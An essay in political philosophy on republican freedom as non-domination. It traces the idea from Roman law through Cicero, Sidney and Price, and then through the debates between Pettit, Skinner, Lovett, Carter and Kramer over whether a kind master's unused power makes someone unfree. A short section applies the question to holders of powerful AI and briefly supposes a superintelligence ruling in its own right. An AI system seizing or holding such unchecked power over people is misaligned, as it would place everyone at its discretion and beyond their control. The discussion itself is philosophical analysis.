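# Benevolent domination and justice: republican freedom and the holders of powerful AI

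## The kind master and the republican idea of freedom

A slave whose master lets him do as he likes is the standard example in the republican theory of freedom. Republicanism here means a tradition of political thought that runs from ancient Rome to the present, not the American party. The master is gentle, gives few orders and is so easy to fool that the slave lives much as a free man would. Republicans hold that the slave is still unfree. In Persuasion's interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to work out the theory, explained that whatever the slave does, he does only because the master allows it, so he remains subject to the master's will.

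Republicans call this condition domination, meaning subjection to someone's unchecked power to interfere in your choices, whether or not they use it. They define freedom as non-domination, which means that no one has such power over you. The rival view defines freedom as non-interference, so you are free as long as no one obstructs your choices or is likely to. By that measure, the slave of a reliably kind master may be freer than a citizen under strict laws.

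### Free persons and slaves in Rome

Roman jurists sorted people by status before they asked what anyone was able to do. In the *Institutes*, a law textbook that the emperor Justinian issued in the sixth century, *Book I. Of Persons* states that the chief division is between free men and slaves. The Latin words were *liber* for the free person, *servus* for the slave, and *dominus* for the master, from which "domination" comes. The historian Quentin Skinner, the other leading figure in the modern revival of the idea, starts from the same division. Skinner (2001), in *A Third Concept of Liberty*, quotes the *Digest*, Justinian's collection of older legal writings, which defines slavery as an institution that subjects someone, "contrary to nature", to the dominion of someone else.

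A slave with a lenient owner met that definition as fully as a slave in the mines, because nothing in it concerns chains, beatings or commands. In the second century the emperors restrained cruelty by masters. A master who killed his own slave without cause faced the same penalty as for killing another man's slave, and an official who found that a master had treated slaves with outrageous harshness could order their sale. The slaves who were sold remained slaves under a new master.

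The Roman texts support more than one idea of freedom. The *Institutes* define freedom as the natural power of doing what we please unless force or law prevents us, which a believer in non-interference could accept unchanged. Skinner derives the republican idea from the definition of a slave. If everyone is either slave or free, and a slave is a person under someone's dominion, then a free person is under nobody's dominion.

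Grown sons are a problem for this inference. In *Arbitrium and potestas in Ancient Rome* (2025), the ancient historian Valentina Arena explains that a Roman son stayed in his father's power whatever his age. Anything he acquired belonged to his father, and in private law his position was close to a slave's. Yet he was a free citizen and could hold the highest offices. Arena retells a story in which the elder Fabius rode up to meet his son, who was consul that year, and stayed on his horse. The son had an attendant order him to dismount, and Fabius obeyed and praised his son for it. Arena concludes from cases like this that the legal opposite of Roman liberty was being owned by another person, and that being in another's power was a wider condition, compatible with freedom in public life.

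Arena also corrects the modern reading of *arbitrium*, the word behind "arbitrary". In Cicero and Livy it usually meant a considered judgement, and the Romans relied on the good character of the person judging to keep it within bounds. It acquired the sense of unrestrained whim in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. So the jurists offer modern republicans less support than they might wish. The broad claim that anyone who lives at another's mercy lives in servitude comes from Rome's orators and historians and their later readers.

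### Cicero, Sidney and Price

Cicero told the Senate in a speech against Mark Antony in 43 BC that no cause of war is more just than repelling slavery, because even if a master is not oppressive, it is wretched that he could be if he wished. He was referring to the political subjection of Roman citizens. He owned slaves himself and did not propose abolishing slavery. Elsewhere he wrote that a people under a king lacks liberty, because liberty consists in having no master rather than a just one.

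English readers took up the argument in the early seventeenth century, soon after translations of Livy, Tacitus and Sallust appeared. Members of Parliament accused Charles I of forcing loans from his subjects and imprisoning people without showing cause. According to Skinner, the view of royal power behind these acts troubled them even more. They argued that a liberty the king could take away at his discretion had only ever been a licence, not a right, and that people who live by licence are not free citizens.

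The fullest English statement came from Algernon Sidney, a former parliamentary officer who wrote around 1680 against Sir Robert Filmer's defence of absolute monarchy. Filmer had said that the people's rights come from the grace of the prince. *A Response to Filmer*, an extract from Sidney's *Discourses Concerning Government*, replies that the people would then have no rights, because liberty consists solely in "an independency upon the Will of another". Sidney added that, on Filmer's principles, Magna Carta needed one more clause, saying that it was in force only so long as the king pleased. His second, more practical argument was that goodness does not pass down in families. The sons of Moses and Samuel were not like their fathers, so a nation that trusts a good king is also trusting all his heirs. This practical argument would lose its force against a ruler who was certain to stay good,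 but the first would still apply. Sidney accepted this, calling a man a slave even if he serves "the best and gentlest man in the world", a line quoted in *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple* (Pettit 2002). The court that tried Sidney for treason in 1683 treated his manuscript as a witness against him, and the king's government executed him.

Richard Price, a Welsh minister who supported the American colonists, wrote in *Additional Observations* (1777) that people may happen to enjoy liberty even under the most despotic government, but if it comes from the mildness of the rulers it is only "an indulgence of a precarious nature". People under the power of masters are not free "however equitably and kindly they may be treated", and he held this to be strictly true of communities as well as individuals. The colonists had already been in this position. In 1766 the British Parliament repealed the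 Stamp Act, a tax they hated, but declared in an accompanying act that it had the right to impose such measures whenever it chose. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit compares this to a kindly boss who wants it understood that he is the boss.

### Freedom as non-interference

Thomas Hobbes had defined freedom differently in *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that a free man is one who is not hindered from doing what he has the will, strength and wit to do. Skinner reads this as a polemic meant to discredit the parliamentary writers who had used the Roman idea to justify the execution of Charles I. If only actual impediments take away freedom, then subjects of an absolute king are free wherever he leaves them alone, and they cannot complain that living at his mercy makes them unfree.

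Hobbes counted a man as unfree only when something stops him from doing what he wants to do. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, repeats an objection that he credits to Isaiah Berlin, whose 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* set the terms of the modern debate. If Hobbes were right, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin therefore compared the options in a choice to doors and required every door to be open, including those the chooser does not care to use. Unlike Hobbes, he counted only obstacles that other people impose, so a landslide across the road does not make a traveller unfree.

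Pettit keeps Berlin's image of open doors but adds a doorkeeper who can close any of them at his discretion. While they all stay open, you can walk through whichever you like, but only because he lets you. On Berlin's view you are as free as before, whereas Pettit holds that the doorkeeper controls your choice even if he never closes a door. If your freedom should not depend on your own preferences, Pettit argues, it should not depend on other people's either. The doorkeeper has the same kind of power as the kind master, though you are not his slave, so the disagreement is about ordinary choices as much as about legal status.

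Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, did more than Hobbes to spread the rival idea. He concluded from it that every law takes away some liberty, even a law that protects liberty. Earlier writers had mostly resisted that conclusion. John Locke had said that a law which only hedges us in from bogs and precipices hardly deserves the name of confinement.

Skinner and Pettit explain Bentham's success differently. According to Arena's summary of *Liberty as Independence* (2025), Skinner argues that the older ideal was dominant until the last decades of the eighteenth century, when opponents of the American and French revolutions displaced it because of its democratic implications. He rejects the view that the growth of commercial society was the main cause. Pettit, in the interview, emphasises that the new definition was convenient for people who wanted to say that factory workers were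 perfectly free so long as the owner did not actually use his power over them. Both accounts could be true, since Skinner's concerns why the idea won and Pettit's concerns how people then used it. The interviewer, Yascha Mounk, doubted that the two traditions are so distinct, since John Stuart Mill, who was clearly a liberal, wrote at length against the power of husbands over wives.

### Skinner and Pettit

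Skinner and Pettit recovered the older idea, and each changed the other's mind. In the 1970s and 1980s, Skinner showed that republican writers did not equate freedom with taking part in politics, though many scholars then believed they did. He still thought these writers meant the same thing by freedom as Hobbes and Berlin, and differed only in holding that people must live in a self-governing state to keep it. Pettit drew on this work and proposed a separate concept, which he called "antipower" in a 1996 article and non-domination in his book *Republicanism* (1997). Skinner adopted much of the proposal in *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998). He wrote there that rulers with discretionary powers may use them "with the tenderest regard for your individual liberties", but you will still be unfree, because you continue to enjoy those liberties only through their goodwill.

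Skinner and Pettit both say that the kind master's slave is unfree. They disagree about what else takes freedom away. For Skinner, as Pettit reports his view, interference and dependence both do, while for Pettit only domination does. They therefore differ on how the kind master compares with a fair system of law. The master dominates without interfering. The law interferes, by forbidding things and punishing people, but it doesn't dominate, because those who make it have to follow interests that the citizens share. On Skinner's view the two cases are equally bad for freedom, and on Pettit's the master is worse. Pettit allows that the law "conditions" freedom, as poverty or illness does, by narrowing the range of choices in which a person can enjoy it. Someone in prison under ideal laws is not free to travel, but no one dominates him.

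Skinner suspected a paradox here, the claim that people become free by obeying. Pettit denies making that claim and gives three reasons for ranking domination as worse for freedom than fair law. The old writers scorned the kindly master but hardly criticized fair law. Domination, unlike fair law, leaves people unsure where they stand and lowers their status in the eyes of others. And if interference takes away freedom simply because it restricts choice, then floods and disabilities must take it away too, which Skinner does not want to say. Skinner could answer that lawmakers and masters both have a will, whereas a flood does not. The strength of that answer depends on whether lawmakers can really be made to follow the interests of the people under them. If they can, the will behind the law is not simply an alien one and Pettit's ranking looks right, but otherwise the law dominates people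 as a master does.

Skinner and Pettit may also differ on whether people must be aware of an arbitrary power for it to make them unfree. Skinner says at one point in his lecture that the mere existence of such a power limits our liberty, and at another that our awareness of it does. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, is firm that awareness is not required. Someone who finds out years later that another person had such a power over them was unfree at the time without knowing it.

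### Kind masters with powerful AI

The historian Samuel Moyn (2025), reviewing Skinner's *Liberty as Independence*, complained that Skinner has "never shown much interest in what freedom is for". The complaint is strongest when the master is rich as well as kind. Such a master can supply health, leisure, learning and most of the other things people want freedom for, so the slave may reasonably ask what he lacks.

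Advanced AI could produce masters of this sort on a scale that Sidney and Price had no reason to consider. An AI holder is a person, company or government that decides what the most capable AI systems do. It could be a company that builds such a system and sets the terms for everyone else's use, or a government that takes control of the system. If a society came to rely on these systems for its work, administration and defence, their holders could interfere in almost anyone's choices.

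Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. An AI could meet this definition whether it carries out the wishes of an AI holder or rules in its own right.

If the holders of powerful AI were generous, and everyone lived in safety and comfort at their discretion, would everyone be free? And would that be justice, or only what David Hume called "gentle usage", the humane treatment that the strong owe to creatures too weak to resist them?

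## What makes power over another person domination

Everyone is to some extent in other people's power. A surgeon or a bus driver can seriously harm someone, but republicans do not want to call either of them a master. Republicans therefore need a definition of domination that covers a benevolent master but not everyone who has the power to harm others.

Pettit gave the standard definition of domination in *Republicanism* (1997). As quoted in Dorothea Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020), it holds that one agent dominates another "to the extent that" the first is able to interfere arbitrarily in "certain choices" open to the second. The definition therefore has three conditions: a capacity to interfere, its arbitrariness, and a set of choices that it affects. The words "to the extent that" make domination a matter of degree.

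### The capacity to interfere

Interference means removing, replacing or misrepresenting one of a person's options, or credibly threatening to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) uses the example of riding your bicycle. Someone who runs over the bicycle removes that option. Someone who slashes a tyre replaces it with a worse one, riding the bicycle after a repair. Someone who tells you that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents the option if you are easily cowed.

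According to Pettit, an ordinary offer does not interfere, because you can turn it down. It adds an option and leaves the others as they were. An offer you cannot refuse, however welcome, reduces your freedom in the same way as a penalty. This applies to generous rulers, because people may be unable to refuse much of what such rulers give them.

The capacity must be more or less ready for use. A villain who left his gun at home might come to dominate the people in a park, but he does not dominate them yet. Pettit also holds that a dominator must be aware of his power, so a visitor who unknowingly carries a gun in his bag does not dominate them either.

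A dominator must also be an agent, whether a single person or an organised body such as a company or a government. This separates domination from bad luck. An earthquake can ruin a person's life, but nobody owes the victim a justification for it. Pettit insists on separating the task of securing people against chance and scarcity from that of securing them against what others may try to do to them, in a passage from the 1997 book quoted by Cillian McBride (2015) in *Freedom as non-domination*. A worker whose skills a new machine makes useless has had bad luck. If she then has to accept a job on any terms the employer likes, her bad luck has exposed her to domination. Pettit wants the state to deal with both the bad luck and the domination.

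### What "arbitrary" means

When Pettit calls a power arbitrary, he means only that it is unchecked. Republicans do not use the word in its everyday sense of random or unreasonable. A slave who has studied his master for years may predict him very well, but is no freer for it. If "arbitrary" meant unjust, people would have to agree on what justice requires before they could say who dominates whom. Pettit therefore warns against confusing an arbitrary power of interference with a power of arbitrary interference.

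In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". McBride reports that he did so because "arbitrary" suggests a contrast between acting on a whim and following rules. A government could discriminate against a minority by strict rules, and the minority would still be at its mercy. On the newer definition, as Thomas Simpson sets it out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), you are free in a choice to the extent that nobody has a power to interfere in it that you do not control. You control another person's power if they can use it only on terms you impose.

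Philosophers disagree about how much this changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* treats "uncontrolled" as a clearer word for the same idea. McBride thinks the revision ties freedom more closely to collective self-government, because people can escape domination by their state only by controlling it together. Pettit's earlier wording leaves room for both readings. In 1997 he called interference non-arbitrary if it is "forced to track the interests and ideas" of the person who suffers it. The word "forced" suggests control, but a wise ruler might serve people's interests without consulting them.

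Samuel Arnold and John Harris, whose 2017 article the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, think Pettit's earliest idea was his best. On their account, power is arbitrary unless it tracks the public's interests, meaning what is good for everyone as citizens. Arnold applies a similar test to employers in *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination*. Market pressure forces employers to maximise profits, often against their workers' interests, so he concludes that their power is arbitrary even though competition constrains it.

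Critics of the interest account object that it would allow a benevolent dictatorship in which people have no part in making or contesting the laws. Its defenders can answer that a dictator who merely chooses to serve the public still dominates them, because nothing forces him to serve them. That answer fails if an outside body forces him to and the people have no say over that body either. Frank Lovett, another leading republican theorist, worries instead that if domination is power that fails to serve the common good, a theory of domination adds nothing once we know what the common good is.

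In *What counts as arbitrary power?*, Lovett argues that power is arbitrary unless effective rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows what they are. This account is close to the traditional idea of the rule of law, and it explains why even a harsh legal code can be worth having. If a new law allows a powerful man to put his neighbour in the stocks but forbids whipping, the man no longer decides alone what happens to his neighbour.

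On Pettit's 2012 account, people escape domination only if they themselves control the power they are subject to, directly or through institutions in which they share, so rules alone are not enough.

Lovett imagines a society in which one group holds unchecked power over the others and uses it for its own benefit. The others are too weak to challenge it, so they ask only that its privileges be written down and that independent judges enforce the written rules impartially. The powerful group agrees, since the rules will favour it anyway. By Lovett's standard, this reform reduces domination and might end it. In 2010 he said that apartheid in South Africa might have stopped being domination if officials had strictly followed explicit rules, though it would still have been oppressive. By the other two standards, the reform changes nothing essential, because the rules don't serve the weaker groups'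 interests and those groups don't control them.

Suppose a second reform requires the judges to strike down every rule that harms the weaker groups, whose members still cannot vote, bring a case or become judges. This seems to satisfy Arnold and Harris's standard as well, but not Pettit's, which would not be met until the weaker groups had an equal share in controlling the rules.

People in that society live under clear rules that work for their benefit, but they depend on the judges much as they once depended on the rulers. If the judges stopped caring about them, the people could do nothing about it. This is a good reason to prefer the control account. The account's weakness is that hardly any individual has meaningful control over a modern state. Pettit asks only for an equal share of control, but the more his account depends on whether a share is fair, the harder it becomes to define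 domination without moral judgements, as he wants to.

### Why goodwill is not a check

Pettit requires the check on a power to be external to the person who holds it. In a passage that Simpson quotes, he says that someone who has concluded that interfering would be wrong might still interfere, "whether out of weakness of will, out of malice" or from some other motive. An external check removes the option of interfering, penalizes it, or puts it "cognitively off the menu". A mental obstacle counts as such a check only if it disables the person, as a phobia does. A moral commitment doesn't count, because its holder can still act against it or give it up.

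The whole theory depends on this requirement. If a master's good conscience were a sufficient check on his power, his slave would be free, and republicans would lose their main example of domination. Simpson accepts that republicans need the requirement but argues that it implies that everyone is dominated, because everyone lives among people who could gang up on them and who are restrained partly by morality.

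An external check can deter interference without making it impossible. Your neighbour is physically able to hit you, but laws against assault mean he risks punishment if he does. The check doesn't have to be a law, since Pettit allows that social norms, or the prospect of being ostracised, may be enough to keep richer people from using some of their powers.

Some historians and philosophers think that republicans have become too indifferent to character. Melvin Rogers, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, studied nineteenth-century Black American writers such as David Walker and Maria Stewart. They wanted freedom from the arbitrary power of white Americans, and they also wanted white Americans to stop regarding Black people as worth less. Legal penalties alone could not achieve the second aim. Rogers's evidence shows that people protected by external checks may reasonably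 want respect too. He still regards the checks as necessary, and his evidence does not show that respect could replace them.

A person can also interfere with someone without dominating them, which is the opposite of the kind master's case. In Pettit's example, Andrea wants to drink less, so she gives Bob the key to the alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. One evening she pleads and he refuses. Bob interferes with her choice but does not dominate her, because he is following her own instructions.

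In Simpson's variations on the example, Bob withholds the key because Andrea annoys him, or because he has decided for himself that she drinks too much. Either way he dominates her, and in the second case he is also a paternalist, someone who interferes with another person for that person's own good. Andrea's evening is the same whether Bob follows her instructions or his own opinion of what is good for her. The difference is who decides what happens to the key. A master who never interferes still dominates, though he is not a paternalist.

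The example takes for granted the institutions that this kind of control relies on, even between friends. If Bob's sense of honour were all that ensured he gave the key back after a day, Andrea would depend on his goodwill. She controls him because the cupboard is hers and she could call a locksmith or, in the end, go to court.

### Basic liberties and the eyeball test

The last condition in Pettit's definition, that the power affects "certain choices", is vague about which choices matter. A person who takes the last seat in a café interferes with whoever wanted it next, but nobody would call this mastery. Pettit's later work specifies the basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for living well in a society and that all its members can enjoy at once. Power over someone's basic liberties makes that person unfree, while power over a trivial choice may be a minor evil.

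Pettit sets two limits on what can be a basic liberty. Everyone must be able to exercise it at the same time, which rules out a liberty to take whatever you want or to drive on either side of the road. It must also remain worth having when everyone uses it. If everyone in a meeting could speak whenever they liked, nobody would be heard, so the basic liberty is to speak under rules of debate. Within those limits, the list of basic liberties should be as long as possible. It includes freedom of thought, speech and association, and the freedom to move, to own and trade property, and to change jobs. The details depend on a society's culture and technology, so a free Roman needed different liberties from a free person today.

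No society can protect these liberties perfectly, and Pettit uses the eyeball test to judge how much protection is enough. People have enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere with them. He uses the same test to judge whether the list of liberties is long enough.

The test is whether a person has good reason to fear or defer to someone, not whether she feels afraid. A timid person who fears an equal with no power over her is still free, and a slave brave enough to defy his master is still unfree. Deferring to someone because you want their affection does not fail the test either. The test works best for masters whose goodwill might run out. If a master were certain to stay kind whatever his slave did, it would be harder to say what the slave had good reason to fear, though the slave would still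 be unfree by Pettit's definition.

Republicans often call private domination, such as that of a husband or employer, *dominium*, and public domination by a government *imperium*. Law can protect a worker from an employer, and welfare payments can free her from having to accept whatever the employer offers. But a state strong enough to do this could also dominate her, however good its officials were. Pettit's solution is for citizens to share equally in controlling the state, so that the law restricts them only as Bob restricts Andrea. He has a separate "tough-luck test" for whether citizens share control in this way.

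### A horse, a parent and a rich neighbour

Pettit compares the kind master's slave to a horse whose rider lets it choose its own way. The rider keeps hold of the slack reins, so the horse goes where it likes only until he wants something else. He can interfere, knows he can, and is not under the horse's control. A law against cruelty to animals would limit what he could do to the horse without giving the horse any control over him. The comparison does little to show what a free person is owed, because a horse cannot be a citizen who looks others in the eye as an equal.

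Parents are a harder case. Pettit acknowledges that in a state of nature, loving parents dominate their children just as much as cruel ones do. The feminist philosopher Eva Kittay rejects such conclusions and holds that carers dominate only if they abuse their power. Republicans reply that laws against abuse were meant to reduce unchecked power inside the home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a relationship can be very valuable as a whole even if some parts of it are not. Giving children legal rights made them less subject to arbitrary power without making family life worse. Families probably cannot exist without some arbitrary power, so non-domination is one good among several.

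The accounts of arbitrariness also give different results for babies. A baby cannot control anyone, so on Pettit's 2012 account its parents' power is necessarily uncontrolled by the baby. But courts and social workers can make parents serve the baby's interests, so the interest account describes more naturally what good child protection achieves. This does not count much against the control account for adults, who can take part in controlling those with power over them. Pettit reserves the status of a free person for adults of sound mind.

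A very rich neighbour does not necessarily dominate anyone. Pettit holds that even if she travels by private plane while you take the bus, you can be equally free as long as the law protects you both equally well and you have enough to use your basic liberties. But inequality can turn into domination if, for example, she owns the only business in town that would employ you, because you then depend on her for your living. In his earlier work, Lovett stressed how much a person would lose by leaving a relationship. If you could easily find an equally good job elsewhere, she would have little power over you.

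Inequality may not even be necessary for domination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreas Schmidt imagines two equally fast gunslingers in a state of nature. Each could kill the other at any moment, so he concludes that they dominate each other. Callum Zavos MacRae replies that each depends on the other's will but neither dominates, because what is wrong with slavery is unequal status. This is close to Niko Kolodny's view that the real evil is subordination, or ranking as another person's inferior.

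### The mugger

A mugger in a park points a gun at you and demands your money. Pettit thinks the mugger dominates you, since for the moment you can do nothing without his permission. Gädeke disagrees and poses a dilemma. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, the mugger dominates everyone in the park he could shoot, including a sunbather who has not noticed him. If he dominates only the person facing the gun, domination requires actual interference and the theory loses what made it distinctive. Pettit can exclude people the mugger has not seen, because his theory requires dominators to be aware of their power, but Gädeke thinks the dilemma remains.

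Gädeke avoids this problem by arguing that domination always rests on laws or social norms that empower some people and disempower others. An ordinary mugger has only an opportunity, which he loses if someone comes along who will stop him. In a deeply sexist society where the police and courts tolerate attacks on women, a man who robs a woman has a power that no passer-by can take away. He therefore dominates her, though he would not dominate a man he robbed in the same place. Women who stay out of his sight are still disempowered by these norms, a condition Gädeke calls systemic domination. A supporting example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a man who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaveholder. He can overpower the slaveholder for a few minutes, but that hardly amounts to dominating him.

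Pettit still holds that someone with little power overall can dominate another person by seizing a passing opportunity, and he treats whether the power is passing or lasting as one of the ways in which domination varies. Gädeke's best reply is that even ideal institutions can only make muggings rare. If a mugging were domination, non-domination would seem to require only that interference be unlikely, and republicans would have adopted their opponents' position.

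The dispute makes little difference for a benevolent human ruler, because such a ruler's power lasts and depends on many other people's cooperation, but it could matter for a nonhuman one. Gädeke says she is not considering a deity or an alien so powerful that it would need nobody's support. A superintelligence that ruled in its own right might be such a being. Pettit's definition would cover it without modification, provided that it counted as an agent.

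### An account with no right of appeal

Suppose a woman finds her customers, receives her payments and keeps her records through one online service. The company's terms allow it to close any account at its discretion, and it hears no appeals. Companies are agents on Pettit's view, and he lists the power of corporations over consumers among the forms of private domination. Closing the account would remove some of her options for communicating and trading, which are basic liberties. If she could move her business to a competitor in an afternoon, the company would have little power over her. But if she would lose her customers and records by leaving, the company dominates her, even if it has never closed an account unfairly and its managers would be ashamed to do so. The power to close an account used only for a game would be much less serious.

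The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouses where algorithms set the workload and can cut workers' hours or dismiss them, and workers usually can't contest the outcome. Some theorists would say that such a system dominates people by itself. Pettit and Lovett look for an agent behind it. Here the agent is the company, which chose the software and can overrule it.

The company could publish exact rules for closing accounts and let an independent body enforce them. That might satisfy Lovett, even if the company wrote every rule to suit itself. Pettit would also require that the woman share control over the rules, for instance through consumer law that she and other citizens can influence.

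## Whether an unused power takes away freedom

The republican case against freedom as non-interference depends mainly on an argument about the kind master's slave, which has six steps:

1. The master does not interfere with his slave and is unlikely ever to do so.
2. The slave is nevertheless unfree.
3. If freedom were non-interference, the slave would be free.
4. So freedom is not the same thing as non-interference.
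5. The slave is unfree because his master has an unchecked power to interfere with him.
6. So anyone subject to such a power is to that extent unfree, even if its holder never uses it.

Anyone who accepts the first three steps has to give up the rival theory. Republicans also need step 5, because it explains why the slave is unfree and so lets them extend the conclusion to workers, wives and citizens.

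Step 3 follows from the definition of non-interference, and few people dispute it. Nearly everyone shares the judgement in step 2, but people form it by thinking of real slaves, whose masters beat, sold and bequeathed them. That judgement may be less reliable for a slave whose master will certainly never do any of these things. Most of the debate has been about steps 1 and 5.

### Combinations of actions

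The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer agree that slaves are unfree, but they deny that a master who doesn't interfere leaves his slave's ordinary freedom intact. They use a strict version of freedom as non-interference, called pure negative freedom, in which you are free to do something unless another person makes it impossible for you. They count combinations of actions, so a threat can reduce your freedom even though it makes no single action impossible. If a mugger demands your money or your life, you can still keep either one, but not both.

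Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, explain how an unused power can reduce freedom with Joel Feinberg's comparison of a person's liberties to railway lines. Each choice of track leads either to a main line with many further branches or to a siding. A slave may be free to criticise his master today and free to go to town tomorrow. But if criticism would make the master lock the gate, the slave is not free to criticise him and then go to town, even if he has never tried.

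Nobody can be sure what a master would do, so Carter and Kramer weight each combination of actions by the chance that no one would block it if the slave tried it. A slave who avoids punishment by watching his words or keeping his master in a good mood therefore has less freedom than someone who doesn't have to do either.

In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008), Carter calls the result the equivalent-judgements thesis. Two people who define freedom differently can still give very similar answers about who is freer than whom, or how freedom is distributed in a society. He concedes that some liberals have overlooked how domination restricts freedom, but he blames this on their poor grasp of their own definition. He does not claim that the two definitions mean the same thing. Domination and the loss of negative freedom might be a single phenomenon, or two that usually occur together.

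Carter and Shnayderman set out the conditions under which a slave would be virtually as free as anyone else on this view. The master must be extremely unlikely to interfere, whatever the slave does, and extremely unlikely to sell him, give him away, or die without having arranged for his release. The master must also have his own reasons for not freeing the slave now. Carter and Shnayderman call this combination "mind-bogglingly unrealistic". These conditions cover Sidney's practical worry about a good king's heirs, so defenders of non-interference can take that worry as seriously as republicans do.

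### A kinder and kinder master

Suppose that on Monday a slave can criticise his master or keep quiet, and on Tuesday he can go to town or stay at home. That gives him four plans. If he criticises his master on Monday, there is some chance that the master will lock the gate on Tuesday. Otherwise the master never interferes. A free neighbour can carry out all four plans. A simple measure of the slave's freedom is the chance that his master would let him complete a plan, averaged over the four.

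| Chance that the master locks the gate after criticism | Chance that the slave can criticise and then go to town | Average over the four plans | Could the master lock the gate at will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% | Yes |
| 40% | 60% | 90% | Yes |
| 4% | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | Yes |

By a measure like Carter and Kramer's, the slave becomes freer as his master becomes kinder, and in the last row he is as free as his neighbour. Pettit considers him unfree in every row, because the master could lock the gate if he chose to.

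A two-day example makes a mild master look more harmless than he is. Suppose the slave wants to criticise his master every Monday and go to town every Tuesday for a year. If there is a 4% chance each week that the gate will be locked, independently of other weeks, he has only about a 12% chance of completing the plan. Even if the weekly chance is one in a thousand, there is about a 5% chance that he will find the gate locked at least once. Carter and Kramer also count long combinations of actions like this one, so on their view small risks that continue for years can take away a good deal of freedom, and the loss disappears only as the chance approaches zero.

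Kramer accepts this result and defends it with the example of a gentle giant, who is strong and clever enough to subjugate a whole village but loathes the idea and goes to live in distant hills. It seems odd to say that the giant makes the villagers unfree, but this is partly because he has left. If he lived in the village square and everyone knew that only his good nature could restrain him, he would look more like a master.

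### Probability and power

Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson made a related argument in *Freedom from Fear* (2007), that we should be concerned with how probable interference is, not with its mere possibility. Pettit replied in *Freedom and Probability* (2008) that what matters is other people's power to interfere, which they have even when they are unlikely to use it. The philosopher Jonah Goldwater traces the disagreement to Pettit's wanting a slave's unfreedom to follow necessarily from his having a master, whereas Carter and Kramer concede that, on their account, whether anyone will interfere with the slave depends on likelihood and contingent fact.

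Probability still matters in Pettit's view. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit says that someone under another person's power has two grounds for concern. One is that the other person may use the power, which is more worrying the likelier it is. The other is that the power exists, which remains a concern however unlikely its use. Kolodny objects that republicans are worrying about a merely possible world in which the master behaves badly. Pettit replies that the master's power is a fact about the actual world. It consists in what he can do now, which distinguishes it from a power that someone might acquire later.

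Another difficulty, raised by Carter and Shnayderman, is that if the mere possibility of interference takes away all of a person's freedom, actual interference cannot take away any more, so the slave of a cruel master is no less free than the slave of a kind one. Their main target is Christian List and Laura Valentini, who think that possible constraints of every kind, including just laws, make people unfree. But Carter and Shnayderman add that Pettit himself has acknowledged that judgements like this one about the slaves are implausible. His two grounds for concern explain why the cruel master's slave is worse off, but they do not show that he is less free.

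The same authors compare two people subject to the US Patriot Act, which gave the executive new powers after the attacks of September 2001. Joe is a white, Christian insurance worker with a family in rural South Dakota. Musa is a devout Muslim student from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics in the United States. On List and Valentini's account, the Act reduces both men's freedom equally. If the loss is instead measured by the probability that officials will use these powers against each man, Musa loses far more, which is surely closer to how the two men would describe their positions.

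Some republicans want to take account of such differences. In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Laborde considers members of racial and sexual minorities who live in fear of rogue police officers or harassers. She understands republican unfreedom as subjection to a risk of arbitrary interference, and argues that in specific circumstances this unfreedom can depend on what people are warranted in believing about the risk. A republican who agrees with her can say that Musa is less free than Joe. But the more weight republicans give to risk, the weaker their grounds for saying that a master who poses no risk makes people unfree.

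### Flattering a jailer

Pettit's best-known argument against measuring freedom by how likely other people are to obstruct you is that you would then become freer whenever flattery made them less likely to do so. He calls this "liberation by ingratiation" and thinks no plausible theory of freedom can allow it. Pettit argues that if a prisoner cannot free himself by learning to like his cell, he cannot do it by ingratiating himself with the jailer either.

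Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, sets out Kramer's reply. A bully called Barry stops Ernest from eating an apple, but will let him eat it later if he grovels first. Ernest grovels and gets the apple. Kramer denies that this has given Ernest a new freedom, because from the start he could eat the apple later by grovelling first. Barry has removed every combination of actions in which Ernest eats the apple without grovelling, and that is a loss of ordinary negative freedom.

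This reply is convincing if Ernest has to keep flattering Barry, but less so if he wins Barry over for good. From then on Barry blocks nothing, so by Kramer's measure Ernest has more freedom than he started with, and he got it by grovelling. Kramer could accept this and say that befriending a bully is one way to escape him. On Pettit's view, Ernest would still be eating his apples only with Barry's permission.

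### Whether the theories favour different societies

If the two theories always recommended the same laws, their disagreement about the kind master would matter little in practice. Moen (2020), in *The Republican Dilemma*, concludes that Carter's equivalent-judgements thesis holds for Pettit's version of republicanism. Laws against assault or unfair dismissal prevent some actions, but they also let people do many things they would otherwise avoid for fear of provoking someone powerful. Reliable rights therefore increase pure negative freedom overall. They also let people pass the eyeball test, so a government promoting either kind of freedom would set up much the same institutions.

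According to Moen, republicans could make the theories diverge by demanding protection that depends even less on what powerful people happen to want. This would require more restrictive laws, and citizens who take an active part in politics and monitor officials. Not everyone wants to live like that, so the state would have to encourage people to want it. But Pettit thinks the state should be neutral between ideas of a good life, so he must either give up this neutrality or accept that promoting republican freedom also promotes pure negative freedom. Moen allows that the more demanding ideal could still be useful for criticising citizens who take no interest in politics.

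Moen's conclusion is plausible for societies in which people with unchecked power are likely to use it. Kramer makes a similar assumption in a passage that Carter and Shnayderman quote. He says that the best way to make oppression unlikely "will typically be" to stop anyone from accumulating the power to oppress. A ruler whose goodwill was certain would be an exception. Limits on this ruler's power would not make interference less likely, and might prevent the ruler from doing something useful. Someone who cared only about non-interference would have no reason to impose them, whereas a republican still would, even if the two agreed about almost every government in history.

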